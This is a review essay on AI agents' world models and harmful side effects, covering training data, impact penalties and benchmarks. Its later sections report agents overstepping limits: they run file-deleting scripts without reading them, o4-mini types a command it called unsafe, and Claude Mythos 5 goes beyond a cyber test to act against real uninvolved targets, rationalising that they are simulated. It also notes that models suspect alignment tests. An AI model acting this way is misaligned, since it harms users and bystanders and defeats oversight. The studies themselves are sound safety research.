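Their solution is to start during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, this model read 200 billion tokens of agent recordings. The forecasts they inserted into many of the recordings of research and mathematics tasks added only about 3 billion tokens. The table shows average scores on seven sets of search questions. One comparison model used the data-generation method of early experience.

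| Mid-training | Later fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After ordinary reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary recordings | actions only | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary recordings | forecasts and actions | 37.4 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary recordings | early experience | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| With forecasts | actions only | 39.9 | 45.2 |
| With forecasts | forecasts and actions | 41.8 | 49.1 |

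Reading forecasts in mid-training helped, as long as the model later wrote forecasts itself. A reinforcement-learning method that also rewarded accurate forecasts raised the final score to 50.6.

But the model with early experience counts against the claim that late training can't teach prediction. It had ordinary mid-training and still finished within a point of the model that had forecasts at both stages. So what the model has to predict may matter more than when it starts. In early experience, the model predicts what the environment did after a particular action. The forecasts came from another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, which had read the rest of the recording and summarised the route to the answer without giving specifics. They describe how a successful session continued, so they don't show what a different search would have found. Some of their benefit may also come from DeepSeek's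 skill at planning.

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) train networks from random weights to avoid uncertainty about what a model already knows. The networks solve crafting puzzles, in which the agent combines materials into new items using recipes that appear only in the training data. One network learned to write the next action directly. Another learned to work through the recipes and the resulting states in writing before it acted. The second network solved 98.9% of puzzles of up to five steps, compared with 89.5% for the first. Its success rate was 39.3 percentage points higher on puzzles of six to eight steps and 45.8 points higher on longer ones.

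The benefit in Men's study is much clearer than the one Emami's fine-tuned models got from writing out the state in Blocksworld plans. But the written reasoning in Men's study includes the recipes and a search through them as well as the resulting states, and it gives the network more computation for each action, so the gain can't be credited to next-state prediction alone.

Training on every recipe was not enough for a network to solve long puzzles. A network trained only on short puzzles solved 93% of short puzzles at least once in eight attempts, but only 0.8% of medium puzzles and no long ones. Adding 5% of the full number of medium puzzles to the training data raised success on medium puzzles to 52%. For long puzzles, adding 5% raised success to only 11%, while adding 50% raised it to 79%. Similarly, in the automata experiments, networks whose training data covered every transition could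 still fail to combine them.

Men and colleagues also found a risk in late training. When a teacher network with different recipes corrected a student after pretraining, the student got worse at its old recipes and did not fully learn the new ones. They attribute this to how little this kind of training changes a network's parameters. Late training may therefore be good at adding knowledge of an unfamiliar environment but poor at replacing rules the network already relies on. A network would need to replace such a rule if a company changed what "delete" does on its server.

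### Separating the data from the objective

Early experience exposes the agent to more actions and also trains it to predict their results. To find out which of these helps, researchers need to change one and keep the other the same.

In the early-experience study, Zhang and colleagues kept the prediction objective and varied K, the number of alternative actions at each expert state. Success rose steadily as K increased, so wider action coverage helps when the agent learns to predict. For reflection, two to four alternatives worked best. With many more, the alternatives sometimes included other good actions, which made the expert's choice harder to justify.

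Another experiment kept the alternative actions but didn't show the model the results of any action. It used direct preference optimisation, a common fine-tuning method, to raise the probability of the expert's action relative to the alternatives. This improved Llama 3.1 8B by 5.8 points on WebShop and 2.3 on ALFWorld, about half the gains of 11.3 and 5.4 from training it to predict the next state. The preference training was unstable and broke down within tens of steps, so a more stable method might have closed more of the gap. Explanations based on outcomes raised the model's WebShop score from 47.3 to 58.2, but when it justified the expert's actions without seeing any outcomes, the score fell to 25.0.

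The amount of training may also matter. The paper reports the same number of training updates for imitation and early experience, but its figures for ALFWorld are hard to reconcile with this. At 16 examples per update, one pass over the 189,279 transitions takes about 11,800 updates, while the two passes over the expert data take about 2,600. If the batch size was the same in both stages, the agent that learned to predict had several times as much training.

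To test the objective more strictly, Chen and colleagues kept SPA's recordings and moves but masked the descriptions of the current and next states, so the model no longer learned to produce them. The extra training stage then brought no improvement. Leaving the model's own, often mistaken, descriptions in place lowered the Sokoban success rate to 39.2%, compared with 52.7% when the stage was skipped. The benefit therefore depended on correct state descriptions, not on extra practice or the habit of writing down states.

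They then kept the objective but replaced the model's play with random moves, and success dropped from 59.8% with SPA to 20.2%. SPA's loss covers the move as well as the states, so this model also learned to play at random and to justify every move with the same stock sentence. It still solved 50.0% of levels at least once in eight attempts, close to the 53.9% for the model without transition training. The experiment shows that random moves are bad to imitate, but it does not show that they are bad data for learning what moves do. It therefore does not necessarily contradict the Manhattan results, where random walks were the best training data.

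Similarly, in Men's crafting study, success on medium and long puzzles fell almost to zero when two thirds of the formats used to present the training solutions contained poor decisions. Those solutions also skipped the written reasoning, so poor decisions may not be the only cause. But the network had to imitate the poor decisions, whereas early experience uses poor actions only as inputs for predicting the next state and takes its examples of what to do from the expert.

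A predictor can also improve without any new data. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, studied explicit world models that plan movements for simulated robots and other moving objects. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers z, and a predictor P estimates the next one from an action. For a recorded step, the error under any action a is

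E(a) = ‖P(z_t, a) − z_{t+1}‖².

Ordinary training makes this error small for the recorded action a_t but doesn't require it to be larger for other actions. The researchers found that a slightly different action â often had a smaller error. If the planner's goal is the recorded outcome, it would then choose â, even when taking â leads further from that outcome. A predictor can therefore have a low average error and still rank actions wrongly.

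Their remedy is to search for such an action with a single gradient step and add a penalty,

max(0, average of E(a_t) − E(â)),

where the average covers a batch of recorded steps. The penalty does not require knowing what â really does. It relies on the assumption that the action that produced an outcome should explain it at least as well as its neighbours do, which is a sensible prior when outcomes are predictable.

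With the training data unchanged, the penalty improved both models on all six tests, by 4.6 points on average. The researchers repeated the planning with five random seeds but trained each model only once, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. When they cut the training data to 5%, the models with the penalty again did better than those without it, and closed part of the gap to models trained on all the data.

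Wang and colleagues also trained a model on 5% of the data and compared two ways of collecting more. Both methods started from the same recorded states, changed the recorded action by the same small amount and recorded what happened. One method changed the action in a random direction, and the other changed it in the direction the model wrongly favoured. The second method produced better planning in both environments they tested, with the same number of new transitions, so action coverage is more valuable where the model is mistaken.

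In these ablations, the prediction objective accounts for a substantial share of the gains, and in SPA it accounts for all of the gain from the extra training stage. Wider data also help, but mainly when the agent learns from the results. The two contributions can't be added because each depends on the other. A clean experiment would train four agents for the same number of updates, one with prediction and one without on expert transitions alone, and another such pair on expert transitions plus alternatives.

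Training the folder agent to predict the next state from the expert's sessions alone would still not determine what it learns about the effect of a shared deletion. If a technician added a trial deletion to the data without adding a prediction objective, behaviour cloning would just train the agent to copy the deletion.

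## Why training data rarely show harmful side effects

Training an agent to predict the next state can teach it what a damaging action does if its data contain both the action and the damage. For most harmful side effects, the data probably contain neither, because the ways developers collect, filter and score data all tend to leave out harmful transitions.

### How the transitions go missing

Companies record people who are good at the task, and those people rarely cause harmful side effects such as deleting a colleague's folder. Even failures at the task itself are rare in competent behaviour. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, ran an already trained robot policy 8,000 times on ten simulated tasks and got only 238 failures. More than 60% came from two tasks, and one task produced none.

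Filters then remove many of the failures that do occur. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) notes that imitation learning typically discards the many failed attempts robots produce. This makes sense for behaviour cloning, which would copy the mistakes. But a filter that checks only whether the task was completed can keep harmful sessions as examples to copy. If the folder agent's task is to free space, a session that does so by deleting a shared folder counts as a success.

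Many training environments also contain nobody to harm. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* that the agent is the only decision-maker in ALFWorld, WebShop and StableToolBench. For example, nobody else lives in ALFWorld's houses, so an agent that throws away food there doesn't deprive anyone of it.

Reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems, because an agent that learns by trial and error may delete shared folders many times. But if the reward is the space freed, colleagues losing their files doesn't change the reward. The agent may not see that loss if it observes only one user's screen.

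### A worked example

Suppose a company records N = 100,000 sessions. The expected number of useful examples of a shared deletion is

N · o · h · k · v,

where o is the number of opportunities per session, h the chance that the demonstrator deletes the folder at each opportunity, k the chance that the session survives filtering, and v the chance that the recording shows the loss to other users.

Suppose that one session in ten presents an opportunity for a harmful side effect, reviewers remove nine in ten sessions in which something shared is deleted, and one recording in five shows another user's account. These hypothetical figures illustrate how quickly the factors multiply to make visible examples of harm rare.

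| Demonstrator | Chance of deleting | Deletions | Left after filtering | Left with visible damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 0.01% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Careful, with 1% of commands replaced at random | 0.34% | 34 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Random choice among rename, archive and delete | 33% | 3,333 | 333 | 67 |

With the careful demonstrator, the data have a 98% chance of containing no useful example. Recording a million sessions would still leave an 82% chance of none, and the company would need five million to expect one. If the company dropped the filter and recorded every account, the original 100,000 sessions would yield 34 examples with the second demonstrator.

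If the company records on a test server that has no shared folders, the damage can't happen there. In that case o and every number in the table are zero, however varied the demonstrator's actions are.

The argument is strongest for damage that competent people can foresee, and weaker for side effects that experts routinely cause without noticing, such as slowing down a server that other teams use. In those cases, the data may contain the action thousands of times but no record of its effect.

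### Predictions after training on successes

Xu's team studied a world model that predicts video from a robot arm's actions. They fine-tuned it on successful demonstrations of picking up a cup and putting it down, then gave it action sequences that had failed on the real robot. In 65 of 71 cases, the predicted outcome was closer to a recording of success than to a recording of the failure. In one example, the arm let go of the cup, but the model predicted that the arm would keep holding it.

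The automatic measure somewhat exaggerates the problem. Of the predictions for 15 failing sequences, it counted 13 as successes, while three human judges counted 8. The result alone also doesn't show that the lack of failures in the fine-tuning data caused the problem.

The team got better evidence by comparing three copies of the model. They continued training one on successful demonstrations alone, and trained the other two for the same number of steps on those demonstrations plus 90 failed and 24 successful runs with altered actions. On demonstrations withheld from training, the success-only model predicted success for 27 of 30 failing sequences, while the better-documented of the other two did so for 10. Adding only the 24 successful runs did not reduce the number of wrong predictions in the half of the test where the team tried it, so the failed runs seem to have been necessary for the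 improvement.

Xu and colleagues argue that a predictor can fit the data while ignoring the action if the data show only one action, a = π(x), in each situation x. For any predictor f(x, a), the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) fits the data equally well without using the action as an input. For example, a folder model that has seen only experts can predict "the colleagues keep their files" for every command and make no errors on its training data.

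If the data show two actions in the same situation with opposite outcomes, a predictor that ignores the action can do no better than give each outcome a probability of one half. Its log loss is then at least 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, per pair, while a predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. But one such pair among two million recorded steps changes the average loss by less than a millionth, so training does very little to teach a predictor a rare contrast.

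This may explain why adding failures isn't always enough. In simulation, Xu's team tested a model whose training data included 300 failed runs among 2,000. It still gave 79% of failing sequences a success value above one half, and it ranked successes above failures no better than chance. The team then compared two ways of adding 140 distinct failures. The average gap between the values for successful and failing sequences was 0.014 when the added failures came from running the policy again, and 0.124 when they came from altering successful demonstrations partway through. The test also used altered demonstrations, which favours the second method, but the difference is large.

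*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) presents a world model that was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations in one domain but still generated realistic failures, such as stopping short of the target. The evidence is a set of examples rather than a failure rate, and the model may have learned about failures before fine-tuning. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that success-only fine-tuning always produces a model that predicts success whatever the robot does.

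### Programs that crash

Software offers a much larger set of recorded failures. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what a machine-learning program will print, including error messages, without running it. Of the 497,056 runs in its training data, 59% had crashed or timed out. On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, it predicted the output correctly 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best model without such training.

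Ko's team says it kept the failed runs because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs. This fits the selection argument, but the team reports no experiment with such a model.

Their results do show that accuracy depends on more than the number of examples. Timeouts and interruptions were about 1.6 times as common in the training data as syntax errors, yet the model identified every syntax error in the test and only 62% of the timeouts. A syntax error is visible in the program, whereas the model has to estimate running time from the size of the data and the network. Similarly, the folder agent could be trained on thousands of deletions of shared folders and still be unable to predict the next one if the listing doesn't show which folders are shared.

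The team also removed runs whose outcome depended on the surrounding system, for example because programs were competing for the same graphics processor. This is reasonable for predicting what a program will print. But slowing down other programs is a side effect, and the removed runs are where one would expect to find it.

### Orders that nobody gave

Ni and colleagues tested language models' predictions about untried actions in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders that take effect at the same time. They fine-tuned the models on records of human games, then replaced one player's orders with alternatives, including random legal ones. A program that applied the game's rules computed what would have happened.

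The table compares their larger fine-tuned model with GPT-6-Sol, which they did not fine-tune. The change score measures how well the predicted changes matched the true ones. False changes are cases where the model predicted that the new orders would make a difference, but they made none.

| | Change score, own orders only | Change score, all orders given | False changes, own orders only | False changes, all orders given |
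| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 44.3 | 77.3 | 59.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 56.5 | 57.9 | 40.4% | 83.3% |

The fine-tuned model predicted the results of untried orders much better when given the other players' orders, which means that much of its error came from guessing those orders wrong. GPT-6-Sol's predictions did not improve, perhaps partly because it often gave different answers to the same question.

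This is weak evidence about selection for success, because the records include losing players' orders and the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining error comes from the orders being untried. It does show a separate difficulty, which is that the consequences of side effects on other people often depend on what those people do next.

In the same study, an agent used a fine-tuned model to choose among candidate orders without knowing the other players' orders. The predicted gain rose with the number of candidates, but the actual gain did not. Searching through more options favours those whose results the model overrates. An agent that considers many ways to free space might likewise choose the command whose damage it fails to predict.

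### What pretraining text can supply

The main reply to the selection argument is that language models learn from text as well as demonstrations, and people often write about things they would never do on purpose. Manuals warn about commands that destroy data, companies publish reports on outages, and forum users ask how to recover deleted files. Text may even overrepresent harmful side effects, because people have little reason to write about routine tasks that go well. A language model could therefore learn that deleting a shared folder removes it for everyone before it is trained on any recorded sessions.

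Pretraining helps models predict consequences. Given all players' orders, a small pretrained model fine-tuned on 20,000 samples predicted 59.7% of Diplomacy boards exactly, while the same network trained from scratch on those samples predicted 32.0%.

Ko's tests of models without special training also give the reply some support. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the type of outcome about equally often for programs that crashed (58.8%) and programs that ran cleanly (59.6%), so it had no obvious bias towards success. Qwen3-Coder-Next did have such a bias, identifying the outcome type for 20.2% of the programs that crashed and 43.2% of those that ran cleanly. DeepSeek reasoned at length before answering and the Qwen model did not, which may explain the difference.

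But general knowledge of a subject does not guarantee accurate predictions. GPT-6-Sol's training data presumably included the rules of Diplomacy. Given everyone's orders, it predicted 40.5% of boards exactly, while a program that treated every order as successful got 51.1%. In the phases where armies move and collide, GPT-6-Sol got 10.1% and that program got 4.8%, but the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model reached 30.8%. The prompt did not include the map, so some of GPT-6-Sol's errors may concern geography rather than rules.

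Text also covers general mechanisms better than local facts. Training data may include the fact that some storage services delete a shared folder for everyone while others only remove it from one account. The agent still has to find out which service it is using and whether anyone needs budget_2025.

Testing an agent on unfamiliar tools and rules would separate what it can work out from what it has read about. The nearest evidence comes from planning puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro applied written rules even when random strings replaced every name, but those puzzles state each action's effects in full and have no bystanders. Ko and colleagues tested their model on three machine-learning tasks absent from its fine-tuning data, and it predicted 53.3% of outputs correctly, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek. However, the programming language and many of the errors were not new to the model.

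A direct test would use an invented tool with a harmful side effect that its name doesn't suggest. One group of agents would get a manual that describes the mechanism without stating the harm, and another would get only recordings of successful use. Researchers would ask both groups what the tool will do to other people's files, then observe whether they use it. None of the studies discussed here includes such a test.

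Even an agent trained on descriptions of a harm may not use that information when it chooses an action, just as Leela's network sometimes found a winning move but did not choose it.

### Penalising side effects nobody listed

Before language-model agents became common, researchers tried to prevent harmful side effects through the agent's objective. A designer can't list everything an agent shouldn't break, so researchers looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. Two well-known proposals date from 2018 and 2019.

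Relative reachability, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. It compares the state s after an action with a baseline b, for example the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)).

Here |S| is the number of possible states, and R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1.

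Suppose a shared folder can be available, archived or gone. From either of the first two states the agent can reach all three, but from "gone" it can reach only "gone". If R counts only whether a state is reachable, archiving the folder has no penalty, but deleting it makes two of the three states unreachable. Deletion therefore has a penalty of 2/3, even if nobody has told the agent that the folder matters.

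Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, instead considers a set of n auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. It penalises an action a for changing how well the agent could achieve them:

penalty = (1/n) Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|,

where Q_i is the success the agent could expect at goal i after that choice. If one of the goals is to open the budget, doing nothing might give a value of 1, archiving 0.95 because the agent would first have to restore the folder, and deletion 0. Deletion then has by far the largest penalty. The absolute value means that the agent also pays for gaining the ability to do more.

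SafeLife, which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley released in 2019, made side effects measurable in a more complex setting. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns and can easily destroy others in the process. The benchmark compares the final grid with the one that would have developed without the agent. In 2020, Turner and colleagues reported that a penalty based on a single randomly generated auxiliary goal reduced the damage in SafeLife with little loss of reward.

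Later work has shifted its focus from what the agent can still do to what people can. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) describes an objective by Heitzig and Potham that aims to preserve people's power to influence outcomes and gives weight to how fairly that power is distributed. The paper stresses that computing reversibility, reachability or power requires a world model that already includes the relevant people, options and consequences.

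The methods differ in where this knowledge has to come from:

| Method | What it must estimate | Source of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative reachability | which states remain reachable after each action | known rules or a learned transition function |
| Attainable utility preservation | how well the agent could still achieve other goals | a transition function, or values learned by trying the actions |
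| Preserving people's power | what each person could still achieve | a model that includes those people and their options |
| SafeLife's damage score | the final grid with and without the agent | the simulator, so the agent needs no model |

Attainable utility preservation can work without an explicit world model. But an agent that learns its value estimates by trial and error has to try a damaging action, or something very like it, to find out what it loses. If the training data don't include deleting a shared resource or anything similar, the penalty won't account for the effects of that deletion.

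If the folder agent's model wrongly predicts that deletion only removes a folder from one user's listing, and that a colleague could share it again, the agent will calculate that every state remains reachable and receive no penalty. The agent can also get the baseline wrong, because it has to predict what would have happened if it had not acted. A model that predicts changes that don't occur, as the Diplomacy models often did, would cause the agent to be penalised for harmless actions.

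Language models might be able to write the necessary world models from a description of the situation. Djaffal and colleagues asked five language models to do this for nine simple games, three times each. Of the 135 resulting world models, 134 passed a strict check that they were internally consistent and could run. Only 28 exactly matched the structure of the reference, and the average agreement score was 0.366 out of 1. Some harmless differences, such as splitting one state into two, also lower the score, so it doesn't measure how often a penalty based on these world models would miss a harm. But the results do show that a world model that runs without errors may still describe the wrong situation.

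Another approach is to make an agent cautious about actions its data don't support, as several offline reinforcement-learning methods do, instead of having it predict consequences. It is again hard to decide which situations to treat as alike. The expert deleted folders whose names begin with "tmp", so a system that compares folders by name would not flag deleting tmp_budget as unusual.

### Making failures on purpose

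If the damaging transitions are missing, developers can create them where they do no harm, as robotics researchers already do in simulators. In *WorldGuide* (2026), noisy controls, random object placements and scripted errors produce a wide range of crude mistakes, such as knocked-over objects. Half-trained versions of the robot's own policy produce subtler ones, such as letting go slightly too early. *ProWorld* (2026) combines simulated failures with demonstrations and runs of robot policies, on the grounds that successful demonstrations contain few mistakes.

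Failed runs are useful for prediction even when they are bad examples to imitate. *Residual Latent Action* added 8,000 failed attempts at pushing an object to a target to the training data. The success rate of a policy trained by behaviour cloning fell from 15.1% to 13.6%, while the average for policies trained inside a learned world model rose from 17.3% to 18.5%. That rise is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is only suggestive.

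Developers can also collect more data where a model is weak. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks. They developed signals that predict where the model will generate plausible but false futures, and used them to choose what to record next. As few as 50 new recordings were enough to adapt the model to an unseen environment. Hansen and Wang conclude that such errors are inherently a matter of data coverage, although experiments by Detkov and Thomson show that the training objective can matter when coverage stays the same.

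More varied training data does not always produce a better world model. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a world model on a robot's own unsupervised play and used it to predict the success rates of 18 policies. The model's predictions had a 0.88 correlation with real-world success, while models trained on other data captured only a narrow set of failures. The model trained on recordings of humans playing with the robot did worst, possibly because those recordings did not resemble what the policies do.

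Learning about one kind of failure may not help with another. When Xu's team left one type of error out of the training data, the model sometimes still improved on it. But for runs with the robot's wrist tilted, the share of failures it scored as successes fell from 83% to 75% in one test group and rose from 58% to 70% in the other. Training on failures with a cup did not clearly help with a cube.

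Adding failures to the training data can also hurt performance. In a simulated kitchen, 5,000 steps of training on failed and successful grasps made a model's predictions more sensitive to the robot's actions but cut its success at opening a drawer from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts. After 20,000 steps, it had recovered to 26. When the researchers labelled every altered run a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, the model predicted worse outcomes for good actions as well, so a folder agent trained that way might refuse to delete anything.

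These studies define failure by the task, which is their most serious limit for side effects. A robot that puts the bowl on the plate but knocks over a glass on the way counts as a success. To collect side effects deliberately, someone must put the glass in the simulator, program it to break and record that it broke. The folder agent's technician can fill a test server with invented colleagues and shared files, then delete everything in turn, but this would cover only the harms the technician thought to include. If one of those folders on the real server also feeds a payroll system the technician doesn't know about, the test won't show how deleting that folder affects payroll.

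## Tests of whether agents foresee and avoid harm

Suppose the technician adds those deletions to the training data, and the folder agent still deletes tmp_budget on the real server. The agent may have failed to predict that colleagues would lose the folder (a prediction failure). It may have been able to predict the loss but never considered it while tidying (a consultation failure). Or it may have considered the loss and deleted the folder anyway (an override).

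A benchmark that only counts deleted folders can't distinguish these failures, because the damage is the same each time. A researcher can ask the agent, outside the task, what the deletion would do. A wrong answer suggests a prediction failure. If the answer is right, the researcher can check whether the agent's written reasoning during the task mentions the colleagues. Neither method is conclusive, because the question draws attention to the loss, and a network may hold information that its output doesn't reflect, as with the fine-tuned planners.

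### Ordinary tasks with damaging results

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) introduces BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 tasks on a realistic Ubuntu desktop. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies the current directory. There are two scripts, and agents often choose one by its name and run it without reading it, which deletes all the files. In another, the user wants to share an agenda with colleagues, and the agent sends the whole document, including the user's private notes.

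A language model judged whether each agent intended an undesirable action and whether it carried the action out. The judge agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs.

| Model | Intended the action | Carried it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% |
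| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Average | 80.8% | 41.3% |

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced this behaviour. A third of the tasks involve contradictory or impossible requests rather than side effects. The two smallest models did the least damage mainly because they were bad at completing tasks.

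Shayegani and colleagues give examples of agents' reasoning but did not count how often agents foresaw the damage. When GPT-4.1 had to post the contents of a file that turned out to be a death threat, its reasoning was about where to click and which keys to press. Agents refuse if the same threat appears directly in the instruction, so this looks like a consultation failure. In an override, o4-mini wrote that the requested command would let every user read and change the files, recommended a safer setting, and then typed the original command. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that creating a 20,000 GB swap partition on a 54 GB disk was unsafe, but went ahead because the user had asked for it.

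An agent that runs the wrong script has failed to predict what the script would do. More training data could hardly prevent this, because no dataset shows what a particular script on a particular user's computer does, and the agent would have had to open the script to find out.

The researchers also added instructions to the prompt. One version asked the agent to consider safety, privacy and feasibility, and another also asked it to pause and reflect before each step. With the second version, the share of tasks in which the agent intended an undesirable action fell from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. A reminder to be careful doesn't teach a model what a command does, so in many of these tasks the agents probably already had the knowledge they needed to avoid the harm. However, every task contains a trap, so the results don't show whether the agents became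 better at telling harmful actions from safe ones or just more reluctant to act.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, automated the search for such cases. Their system takes a harmless computer task, proposes a plausible accident and rewords the instruction slightly to make the accident more likely. It then runs the agent and uses the result to revise the wording. In one case, the user wanted an account with limited privileges, and the agent enabled password login for the whole machine, which made it easier to attack. The search produced harm from Claude 4.5 Haiku for up to 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that span several applications. These figures measure how well the search works, so they are even less suitable than BLIND-ACT's as estimates of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

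Jones and colleagues count only harm that the agent works towards deliberately, not slips such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". This excludes some but not all prediction failures, since an agent can change a login setting on purpose without foreseeing that the change will help an intruder.

Reports from real use suggest that prediction failures are common too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 207 reported incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Agents wrote to or overwrote files in 44% of them and deleted files in 39%, and 42% involved harm outside the agent's project. During one installation, an agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, losing every server configuration in it. The review concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call will do to the file system. It can't give a rate of harm because nobody reports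 sessions in which nothing went wrong.

OS-Harm, another 2025 benchmark, is less useful for this question. According to Shayegani and colleagues, the only indirect harm it covers comes from occasional mistakes due to limited ability or flawed reasoning.

### Knowing a risk when asked

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tests separately whether a model knows about a risk, whether it can identify that risk in a record of an agent's actions, and whether it avoids the risky action when placed in the same situation. All the agents had nearly perfect scores on the knowledge test. They did worse at identifying risks, and on average they passed only 13.3% of the behaviour tests. A system that added a separate verifier reduced risky actions by 55.3%.

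The models already knew about nearly all the risks tested, so ignorance was evidently not the main problem. For the same reason, the tests can't show how agents handle harms they have never read about. They also don't show whether the agents failed to think of a risk or thought of it and went ahead.

A more serious case began with a test of hacking skills in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its assignment and took harmful actions against real people who were not involved in the test. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that no real-world harm resulted.

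In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) replayed the most serious case in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 details suggesting that the target was real and uninvolved. The more details they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person. But its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 details it continued in every run.

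When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still worrying, but the direct order changed the model's behaviour far more than evidence about the consequences did.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found that, depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the harmful runs included explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. Judging only by the written reasoning, the rest look like consultation failures. When a model did consider the harm, it often went on to argue that the target was simulated. When asked, Mythos 5 also became more likely to say the target was simulated as it got further into the task, although it had received no evidence of this.

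Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because every invalid justification they catalogued supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Such cases fall somewhere between a prediction failure and an override, because the model can predict the harm when answering a question but makes a more convenient prediction when a task depends on the answer. More training examples of the harm would not obviously correct this.

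Most of the other models tested also continued in situations where they said continuing would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models. All the scenarios involved cybersecurity exercises, in which parts of the environment may well be simulated, so the findings may not carry over to an agent that manages folders.

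In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for holding back, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of its assignment. But newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence that an agent foresees harm and avoids it for that reason.

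### An accurate simulator that agents rarely use well

One way to rule out a prediction failure is to give the agent correct predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that process images and text try out actions in a simulator, an exact copy of their environment, before acting for real. The four agent tasks were FrozenLake, Sokoban, navigation through a building and manipulation with a robot arm. The table shows how often each model used the simulator at least once, and its average success rate with and without access to it.

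| Model | Used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

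Six of the nine models did worse when they could use the simulator. Llama 4 Maverick, which used it almost every time, had the largest drop. When the researchers made every model simulate an action before taking it, performance dropped further. The models also answered questions about images, with a video model generating the predictions. GPT-5 never used the simulator for these questions, and accuracy barely changed for any model.

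Most failures in the agent tasks came after the simulator had responded. Agents repeated the same actions, kept revising their plans without making progress, or misread the result. They also failed more often on tasks where they called the simulator more, but this may just be because they called it more on harder tasks.

Part of the loss may come from the experiment's design. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real one does, so an agent that checks every action by simulation can run out of steps before it reaches the goal.

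The study measures task success rather than harm. Its closest test of avoiding harm is FrozenLake, where the agent must avoid holes in the ice. With the simulator, GPT-5's success rate on FrozenLake rose from 77% to 89%. Three other models also improved, while four got worse. Each model apparently made only 64 attempts, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. Still, GPT-5's results suggest that an agent can benefit from accurate predictions even if it rarely asks for them.

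### Checking actions before they run

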